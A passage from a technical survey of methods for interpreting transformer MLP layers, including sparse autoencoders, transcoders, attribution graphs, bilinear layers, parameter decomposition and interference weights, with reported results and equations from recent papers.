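One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. No single neuron is as specific to Arabic. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the autoencoder learned only from activations and had no information about their effect on the output.

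To compare features with neurons more generally, one of the researchers rated the interpretability of 412 ranges of activation, both weak and strong, from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not guess what it represented. The median for features was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The difference was smaller in an automated test, in which a language model used a description of a unit to distinguish tokens that the unit promotes from random ones. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

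To measure how much of the layer the features capture, the team replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{extra loss with the reconstruction}}{\text{extra loss with the layer set to zero}}$$

The dictionary with 4,096 features recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 recovered 94.5%. But the larger dictionary has 256 features for every neuron, so it is far longer than the list of neurons it replaces.

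### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes a layer's activations but not how the layer computes them. To find out how a feature before an MLP layer affects one after it, researchers still have to trace the effect through all the neurons in between. Those neurons' responses depend on the input, so a feature for Polish surnames may activate a later feature in one text but not in another.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) addressed this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder has nearly the same formula as an autoencoder, but $x$ is now the vector that enters the MLP layer, and the target is the vector that comes out:

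$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad L = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

It is a wider MLP layer with few active neurons, which imitates the original one. Each feature has an input vector $e_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and an output vector $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). Leaving out attention and the rescaling step, feature $i$ contributes the following to feature $j$ in a later layer:

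$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The dot product is a fixed connection strength, so researchers can read it from the weights.

They tested this by trying to work out what a feature in GPT-2 small does without looking at any text that activates it. They traced its connections back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets, and guessed that it fires on semicolons between academic citations. The text that activated it most strongly confirmed the guess.

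In a blind comparison on Pythia 410M, the researchers found a pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders matched or beat autoencoders at the same sparsity. The autoencoders may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers had tuned the learning rate for transcoders.

*Sparse Transformer* provides a test with a known answer, because its MLP neurons are sparsely active and an ideal method would recover their output vectors. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the autoencoder's, and its features were about 53% more similar to the true vectors. This result probably favours transcoders more than a test on an ordinary model would, since the layer they imitated was already sparse.

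Dunefsky and colleagues also compared transcoder features with neurons on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should choose a later year. In the MLP layer that matters most, a handful of features recovered most of the performance, and it took many more neurons to do the same. But they chose both by how much their activations varied between prompts. Arora and colleagues later found much smaller neuron circuits when they ranked neurons by their effect on the output.

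### Replacing every MLP layer at once

Models often strengthen the same signal over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer then needs a copy of the feature in each one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders instead. A feature in one layer can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

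Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

These transcoders are large because every pair of layers needs its own output matrix. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training one for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of its 16 layers. If every feature can write to all later layers, the transcoder has about 20 billion parameters, while Llama 3.2 1B itself has little more than 1 billion.

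The strictest test is to replace all the MLP layers and let the rest of the model run as usual. When Ameisen and colleagues did this to an 18-layer model, using a transcoder with 10 million features, the modified model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers kept only those on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement on its own prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Such figures mean little unless the reader knows how the researchers chose the prompts.

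The reconstruction error was about 11.5% in the 18-layer model, with 88 features active per token. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, it was 21.7%, with 235 features active out of 30 million. These errors can build up when the substitute runs by itself, because each layer then receives the flawed outputs of earlier layers.

Anthropic's attribution graphs avoid this by correcting the substitute for each prompt. The correction holds the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values in the original model and adds back each layer's reconstruction error. The output matches the original model's exactly only because of this correction. The graph shows how tokens and active features contribute to one another and to the output. The errors appear as nodes with no inputs, so the graph doesn't show where they come from.

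Sometimes these error nodes hide the most important step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

Even a graph with small errors may show a mechanism that differs from the model's. To check, Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the original model and the corrected substitute. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The team therefore uses the graphs to form hypotheses, which it tests by intervening on the original model. In its case studies, these interventions usually had the predicted kind of effect.

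Cross-layer transcoders can also hide the intermediate steps of a computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. The reduced graph is easier to read, but it hides how features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other from layer to layer. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) studied a small logical network whose steps they knew. They found that the transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and that common sparsity penalties encouraged this.

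### Splitting, absorption and disagreement between runs

The features a dictionary contains depend on its size. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. Their dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. One dictionary had over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues tried twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They sorted related features into groups by hand, which takes time and may lose information.

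Splitting can also leave gaps in general features, a problem known as absorption. For example, a feature for US cities might not fire on New York because New York has its own feature. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "US city" and "New York" are perpendicular directions, both present with strength 1. Using two separate features gives a penalty of 2, while using one feature that combines both directions gives √2 ≈ 1.41. The autoencoder therefore lowers its penalty by using the combined feature for New York and leaving the US cities feature off.

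Bricken and colleagues see splitting as partly useful. They suggest that models represent many similar features in similar directions, so a small dictionary gives a summary and a larger one adds detail. Their three base64 features support this. One responds more to letters, another responds more to digits, and the third responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for.

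Matryoshka training tries to preserve both levels of detail. At each training step, it trains several initial sections of the dictionary, each a different length, to reconstruct the activations on their own. The early features therefore have to be general, while later ones can specialise.

A more serious problem is that training the same dictionary again gives different features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders, differing only in their random starting values, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as reproduced if the other transcoder had one with similar input and output vectors. About 9,800 features were reproduced in dictionaries of 32,000, but only about 22,000 in dictionaries of a million, where they accounted for 14% of all activations. A larger dictionary therefore adds mostly features that another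 run would not find.

Results on practical tasks have also been disappointing. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which autoencoder features did no better than ordinary logistic regression on 113 classification tasks. Ye and colleagues cite other studies in which steering a model with such features worked less well than simple methods. A defender can reply that logistic regression needs labelled examples of a known category, whereas a dictionary can reveal categories nobody has thought of, such as base64-encoded text. This supports using dictionaries to explore a model, but not as detectors.

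### How neurons score on the same tests

Ye and colleagues gave neurons the tests that researchers normally use for learned features. In addition to using all the neurons, they tried keeping only the ten most active at each token, so that neurons would be about as sparse as features. As a control, they included a model with random weights. The results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B were:

| Test | Autoencoder | Transcoder | All neurons | Top ten neurons | Random model |
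|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Detecting concepts with a few units | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Separating linked concepts, such as gender and profession | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Learned features have a small advantage on most of these tests, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The random model's scores are a reason for caution about the tests, because its units are nearly as easy to describe as real neurons even though it has learned nothing. A unit that fires on a single word may be easy to describe even if its response is accidental. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their model, the autoencoder also found many features for single tokens, but they could not make much sense of the others.

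One of Ye's colleagues also judged 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 32 of the neurons under the top-ten rule, 35 of the autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features. The transcoder's advantage came mostly from features for simple patterns such as single words. It had 11 features for broader concepts, compared with 8 or 9 for the others. Dunefsky and colleagues got a much better result for learned features, interpreting about four fifths of theirs, although the two studies used different models and raters.

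### Neurons inside the dictionary

The two methods can score similarly and still find different things. Ye and colleagues compared the output vectors of transcoder features with those of neurons. Only 3% of the features closely matched a neuron, and 66% resembled none. The researchers could not tell whether the unmatched features were simpler parts of polysemantic neurons or artifacts of the transcoder.

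Shabalin and Piotrowski reached a different picture by also counting how often each feature is active. They compared both the input and output vectors of features with those of neurons. A gated neuron has two input vectors, $g$ and $u$, but when its gate is strongly positive, its activation is approximately

$$(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big[\big((u+g)\cdot x\big)^2 - \big((u-g)\cdot x\big)^2\Big]$$

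So it is most positive when the input matches $u + g$ and most negative when the input matches $u - g$. The researchers treated these as two separate units. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the same unit. About two thirds of the way through Google's Gemma 3 models, they found:

| Model | Neuron features, share of the dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
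|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The numbers in the first column rise partly because larger models have more neurons, while the dictionaries all had about 262,000 features. Neuron features were rare in early layers and became common only about halfway through the model. Ye and colleagues had examined a layer at about that point, which may be one reason they found so few.

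The share also depends on how the transcoder was trained. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoder of about the same size on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. Neuron features accounted for only 20% of its activations, though the threshold was slightly stricter.

The researchers compared how the outputs of a transcoder and the MLP layer change when the input changes slightly. The cosine similarity between these changes was only about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, even though its outputs matched the layer's much more closely. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while the other features alone scored about 0.05. With one of the two training methods, many of the other features had also stayed close to their random starting values. This suggests that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output without having learned how the layer computes it.

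Substitution is difficult partly because training does not easily recover a layer's components. When researchers trained an MLP layer of the same design and width to imitate the original, only 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in the copy. When the copy was a quarter as wide, 6.3% had a match, although the copy still reproduced most of the variation in the original layer's output.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with the features of a transcoder. From its 131,000 features, they selected the 87 whose output vectors keep at least 40% of their length when projected onto the directions that encode the sum. Of these, 63 closely match the known neurons. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider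 the 24 to be artefacts of training. But removing all 87 lowers accuracy much more than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 seem to carry some of the same information as the 63.

Neurons also made a good substitute for the layer. The researchers kept only the most active ones and trained a single matrix to correct the result. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders, although the layer's output was less accurate. The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the matrix's training directly rewarded matching the original predictions, and the paper describes no such adjustment for the transcoders.

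Transcoders still did better on some narrow features. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the unit that best detected the phrase and checked whether the phrase appeared in that unit's top example. It did for 75.6% of the phrases when the units were transcoder features, and for almost none when they were neurons. Gurnee and colleagues had likewise found that several polysemantic neurons together identify a phrase such as "social security". However, transcoder success rates vary with the training method. In Qwen 3 4B, a standard transcoder succeeded on 2.6% of phrases and a Matryoshka transcoder on 21.7%.

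Transcoder features can also separate a neuron's different meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three polysemantic neurons in layer 22. The transcoder combines small groups of neurons into features that respond only to red. Neurons and transcoder features were about equally interpretable at their strongest activations, but neurons were harder to interpret across the full range of activations. Learned features may therefore be most useful for early layers, rare phrases and weak activations.

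### Mixtures of experts

Mixtures of experts weaken the case for a larger dictionary, because their layers already have so many neurons. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 256 experts with 512 neurons each and a shared expert with another 512, for a total of 131,584 neurons. A typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 features, almost enough for a positive and a negative feature per neuron.

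Shabalin and Piotrowski trained such a transcoder on layer 26. Only 15.8% of its features matched a neuron, and only 25.6% of the neurons had a matching feature. Initializing the features with the neurons' own input vectors raised these figures to 30.7% and 44.0%, which still left more than half of the neurons without a matching feature. The researchers advise against using transcoders of this kind on mixtures of experts.

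Neurons may be more specific in mixture-of-experts models. For 20.1% of the two-word phrases, the best neuron's top example in Gemma 4 26B-A4B contained the target phrase, compared with almost none in dense models. But the shared expert's neurons seemed largely polysemantic, and that expert had at least half of the influence on the output in most layers. The researchers traced only 23 prompts in this model and describe their work on mixtures of experts as preliminary.

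### Building features from groups of neurons

A compromise is to learn features but require each one to be a small group of existing neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) did this in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They collected the neuron activations for many tokens in a matrix $A$, with one column per token, and looked for two matrices whose product comes close to it:

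$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y_{ij} \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, and its entries give each neuron's contribution to that feature. The method keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. $Y_{ij}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at token $j$. Because $Y$ has no negative entries, features can only add to one another, which tends to make each one a recognisable part of the whole. Multiplying a feature by the MLP layer's output matrix gives the vector it adds to the residual stream.

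Shafran and colleagues tested the features in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. More than 75% responded more strongly to sentences about their supposed concept than to neutral ones, a result similar to that for public autoencoders. The researchers also amplified features in the two larger models to steer the text. Their features outperformed autoencoder features and often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples. They used 100 features per layer in this test, while the public autoencoders had thousands. A method that finds so few features may mostly find broad ones, which could be easier to steer with.

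The groups overlap in an orderly way. In GPT-2, the features for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and each day also has some of its own. Amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Thursday's own neurons raised "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered most of the others. Amplifying Tuesday's own neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lowered every other day by at least 2.2. A core neuron has a clear role in the group, though it would look ambiguous to someone who expected it to represent a single day.

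This offers another explanation for feature splitting. If the model builds "Thursday" from a general group of neurons for days plus a few extra ones, a larger dictionary that separates the days reflects the model's own structure. However, Shafran and colleagues tried at most 400 features per layer and do not know whether the method works with thousands.

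## Weights: reading the computation from the parameters

Researchers have read parts of an MLP layer's computation directly from its weights, but mostly in small models. Some train models with a simpler kind of layer that performs slightly worse but whose outputs they can analyse with linear algebra. Others split a trained model's weight matrices into pieces, only a few of which matter on any given text. Weights are hard to read because some large connections are useless, and in a one-layer model researchers needed hundreds of millions of tokens of text to identify them.

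### Why study weights instead of activations

Activations depend on the texts that researchers choose. Learned features do too, since a sparse autoencoder learns from activations on a particular collection of text. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) lists this dependence, and the behaviour of autoencoders on unfamiliar inputs, as open questions. Weights are the same for every text, so a complete account of them would cover inputs that nobody has tried. For example, a model's response to a very rare phrase might never appear in a sample of activations, but the weights must encode it.

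The nonlinearity makes weights hard to read. Projecting a neuron's output vector onto the vocabulary shows what the neuron adds to the model's internal state, but not how the layer combines its inputs. In the Michael Jordan example, adding the "Michael" signal raises the neuron's activation by 0.5 if the surname is Jordan but doesn't change it if the surname is Phelps, so no single number can describe the signal's effect.

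### Bilinear layers

The simplest remedy is to remove the nonlinear function from a gated layer and keep the multiplication:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big((W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

This is a bilinear layer. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, showed how to analyse it. Suppose we want to know how much of some direction $r$, such as "basketball", the layer writes. With $g_i$ and $u_i$ for neuron $i$'s two input vectors and $v_i$ for its output vector, the amount is

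$$r\cdot\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i (r\cdot v_i)(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x)=x^{\top}Q\,x,\qquad Q=\tfrac12\sum_i (r\cdot v_i)\big(g_iu_i^{\top}+u_ig_i^{\top}\big)$$

The output is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, and the matrix $Q$ holds the weights. Since $Q$ is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_j$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, and

$$x^{\top}Q\,x=\sum_j\lambda_j\,(e_j\cdot x)^2$$

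This equation is exact for every input. Each eigenvector is a pattern, and the layer's output along $r$ depends only on how well the input matches each pattern. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a few patterns account for nearly all of that output.

For a two-dimensional example, let $m$ be the "Michael" signal and $j$ the "Jordan" signal, and let one neuron multiply them and write the result to "basketball". Then

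$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad mj=\tfrac14(m+j)^2-\tfrac14(m-j)^2$$

The eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues ½ and −½. For Michael Jordan, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the output is 1. For Michael Phelps, the terms are ¼ and −¼, so the output is 0.

Eigenvectors can also give a simpler description than neurons. Suppose that one neuron computes $m(m+j)$, another computes $j(m+j)$, and both write to "basketball". The sum is $(m+j)^2$, so one eigenvector describes what the two neurons compute together. Because of the squares, an input and its opposite give the same output unless the layer also has constants.

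### What the eigenvectors revealed

Pearce and colleagues first trained networks with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. For each digit, few of the 512 eigenvalues were large. The top two eigenvectors for the digit 5 respond to its horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. Keeping only a few eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors of networks trained from different random starts had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, so they were much more reproducible than the features of large transcoders.

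They also built image masks from the weights alone, each designed to make the network misclassify pictures of other digits as a chosen digit. The masks caused this error more often than scrambled versions did, which shows that the eigenvectors affect the network's decisions.

Another test came from a public interpretability challenge to work out the rule a network uses to label images. The network labels an image "true" if it resembles a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. In a bilinear network trained to label images by the same rule, one eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector showed the hidden picture. The task suits the method unusually well, because squaring gives the same result for an image and its negative. The method could not analyse the challenge's original network.

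To apply the method to a language model, researchers must first choose output directions. A single-layer digit classifier has one output direction for each digit, but a layer in the middle of a language model has no predefined set. The full table of pairwise interactions is too large to read, because for a layer as wide as those of Llama 3.1 8B it would have 4,096³, or about 69 billion, entries. Pearce and colleagues therefore took their directions from sparse autoencoders.

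In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, they found a feature that activates on words such as "not" and "never" and raises the scores of positive words such as "good" and "safe". It needs two inputs, a negation and a feature that would otherwise promote negative words. Its matrix has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative eigenvalue (−0.66), the same arrangement as in the Michael Jordan example. Activations calculated from these two eigenvectors alone correlated with the feature's real activations at 0.66. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit.

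A broader test used models of up to 335 million parameters trained on web pages. For most features, the activation predicted from two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the real activation on tokens where the feature was active. But the result depended heavily on how long the autoencoder was trained. Across a series of autoencoders with increasing training times, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although reconstruction error improved by only about 10%. The analysis of the layer is exact, but it relies on an autoencoder that has its own faults and depends on text.

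Bilinear layers perform slightly worse than the usual gated ones for the same amount of training data. Pearce and colleagues compared models of about 30 million parameters:

| | Bilinear | Gated with ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but the bilinear layer ran faster, so SwiGLU's advantage almost disappeared when training time was equal. A faster implementation of SwiGLU could restore that advantage.

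An existing model can also be converted to use bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually made its activation function linear during 400 million tokens of extra training. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than with the same training without the change, and was still improving. They did not interpret the converted model, so the evidence that bilinear layers are easier to read comes from smaller models.

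### Parameter decomposition in toy models

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained network and looks for a better way to divide up its weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Apollo Research treated all of a network's weights as one long vector and split it into components. They wanted the components to have three properties:

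- Faithfulness: they add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: as few as possible are needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input.
- Simplicity: each involves as little machinery as possible.

A list of neurons fully meets the first condition, but Braun and colleagues considered the list too long and the neurons polysemantic. They use the fact that the sky is blue as an example. A network might spread this fact over many neurons in several layers, yet a single component could still hold it. Removing that component should change the output when, and only when, the network uses the fact.

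Their method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It keeps only the top contributors, trains them to reproduce the original output, and penalises components that span many directions or layers. They tested it on three toy networks whose workings they knew, including the toy model of superposition and a network that computes more functions than it has neurons. The components matched the known mechanisms in all three, with small errors.

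The method was sensitive to its settings and required too much computation for larger networks, partly because every component was as big as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation and made the method more robust, but still demonstrated it only on networks slightly larger than those in the original work.

### Decomposing a language model

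Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version to a small language model at the company Goodfire. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W=\Delta+\sum_c w_c\,r_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction, $r_c$, and writes another, $w_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A neuron's input weights are one such piece of $W_{\text{in}}$, and its output weights are one such piece of $W_{\text{out}}$, but a learned piece can span many neurons.

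A second network estimates each piece's importance $g_c$ at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). The method then scales each piece by a factor $m_c$ and requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same for any factors with

$$g_c\le m_c\le 1$$

So it must be possible to remove the unimportant pieces completely, partly, or in any combination. This is a much stricter requirement than being able to remove them all at once. If two pieces write opposite vectors, removing both changes nothing but removing only one does damage, so the method has to treat both as important.

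The strict rule also prevents the method from creating a separate piece for every text, each of which would reproduce the model's output on that text and explain nothing. Under the rule, the pieces for other texts may be switched on at any time, and their sum would ruin the output. Since nobody can test every combination, training uses some random combinations and some that an optimiser chooses to damage the output as much as possible.

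The model has four layers, 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, and 67 million parameters. The researchers decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the embeddings. They allowed 38,912 pieces, but the decomposition used about 10,000, with an average of 205 important at each token. Those 10,000 pieces cover the attention layers as well as the MLP layers, yet they are fewer than the 24,576 pieces that the model's 12,288 MLP neurons alone would make.

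Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the pieces reproduce the model by its loss, and by the share of the original training that would give the same loss:

| What remains of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
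| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces labelled as important therefore capture most of the loss reduction but miss much of what the model learned late in training. The results were far worse with the most damaging combinations. After a 20-step search for such a combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, slightly more than the 0.7 that results from halving the probability of a prediction the model had been certain of. After 160 steps it was 25, so the predictions were unrelated to the original ones.

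This is a serious failure by the method's own standard, because the search changed only pieces that were supposed not to matter. The researchers reply that perfect robustness would be the wrong goal, since an adversary could always combine individually harmless noise from many unused pieces until the total is harmful, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

### How the pieces compare with transcoder features

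When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, the pieces increased the loss less than equally sparse transcoders did. Part of this advantage came from the training objective, because the pieces were trained to preserve the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to preserve only each layer's output. With matched objectives, neither method was consistently better.

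To compare how coherent the units are, the researchers asked a language model to pick out the one example in a set that did not activate a given unit. The pieces did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. The test did not include neurons, so it is unclear whether the pieces are easier to understand than neurons.

The clearest advantage is that the pieces do not split. Allowing up to four times as many pieces left the number in use about the same, whereas transcoders with larger dictionaries use more features. If this result holds in larger models, the number of pieces would reflect the model rather than the researcher's choice.

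The pieces also show that a small circuit can produce an answer without fully explaining it. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that raise this to about 90% on their own. Two in the first MLP layer and two in the last attention layer detect "princess" and carry the information that she is female to the next word. The other two, in the third MLP layer, respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Adding the worst choice of the remaining pieces dropped the probability below 0.05%. The six leave out the pieces that suppress other answers. A circuit that held up better in such tests had 150 pieces, and the researchers did not try to explain all of them.

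The researchers also edited the model by hand. One piece in the third MLP layer is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They changed the direction it writes so that the model would continue with "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, but they had picked an easy case. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

Even a perfect decomposition of this kind would leave some of the MLP layer unexplained, because it divides $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ separately and the pieces still interact through the activation function of thousands of neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues traced these interactions with gradients, which measure influence on one text but do not give a general rule. Their preliminary measurements suggest that the interactions are simpler than they could have been.

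### Attempts on larger models

The researchers called their approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. One reader questioned its reliance on pieces that matter on few tokens, since the circuits most worth finding might be active on many. A reply on LessWrong conceded that the method would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer if every token used all of them.

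Early results in larger models were poor. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied Goodfire's method to one matrix in each of three models and compared it with two alternatives. One is a transcoder, which they treat as a special case of parameter decomposition. The other is their own method, in which each piece switches on and off together with a feature of the residual stream. A judge model had to find the odd one out among five examples, so guessing would score 20%:

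| Method | GPT-2 small, MLP input matrix | Gemma 2 2B, MLP output matrix | Qwen 3 8B, attention output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's method | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Goodfire's pieces were therefore no more coherent than chance in the two larger models. They were also no better than random pieces for changing one feature without disturbing others. The comparison may be unfair because the method was designed to decompose a whole network with careful tuning, but the scores hardly improved when Cao and colleagues ignored low importance values.

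Their own method scales better because they gave up some of the original aims. They train the pieces to reproduce a matrix's output on real text, without requiring the pieces to add up to the matrix itself. The method therefore reveals little about inputs unlike the training text, and learning about such inputs was the main reason for studying weights. They used it to decompose all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. In the MLP layer they examined most closely, a piece of the input matrix that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox connects strongly to a piece of the output matrix for news in general.

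### Interference weights

Researchers can read the connections between transcoder features from the weights, but not all of these connections matter. Features in superposition overlap slightly, so even unrelated ones end up connected.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied how common such connections are in a trained model. They call a connection between interpretable units through the residual stream an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Their model, built at Anthropic, has one layer, 1,024 neurons and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, added back the transcoder's error, and calculated every connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores. This gave 331 million connections, about a hundred times the model's parameter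 count.

In one example, the model processes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" in fragments, and the correct fragment after "IN" is "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make predictions worse.

Turner and colleagues used two measures to separate such connections from useful ones. Effectiveness estimates how much a connection changes the model's predictions. For a connection of strength $w$ to the score of an output token, it is

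$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p\,(1-p)\big]$$

where $s$ is the strength of the source, $p$ is the probability the model gives the token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. A strong connection to a token that is never plausible at that point scores close to zero. The connection to "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the most effective ones from "IN".

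Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the connection is removed, so it is negative for a harmful connection. It is closer to what researchers want to know, but calculating it takes a lot of compute because most connections help on some tokens and hurt on others. The team measured it for a random sample of 7,765 connections, using a billion tokens.

In that sample, 47.6% of the connections were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. The remaining 40% or so were harmful on average, though many of their effects were too close to zero to be sure. Their total harm was about 8% of the total benefit from the helpful connections. Deleting connections gives another estimate of the amount of interference. Deleting the least effective 70% of all connections raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. So between about half and five sixths of the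 connections are interference, depending on how small an effect counts as irrelevant.

A connection's size was a poor guide to whether it was helpful, since helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. The largest connections of a feature that responds to Chinese text promoted Chinese characters, as expected, but those of a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages promoted fragments of Arabic. Effectiveness was a more reliable guide. The most effective connections were nearly always helpful, though moderately effective ones could be either helpful or harmful.

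Some large connections are misleading because they cancel each other out. For example, one feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. Position affects the feature both directly and through attention, and these two effects almost exactly cancel. The feature depends instead on attention to earlier code, and direct negative connections stop it from firing on most other tokens.

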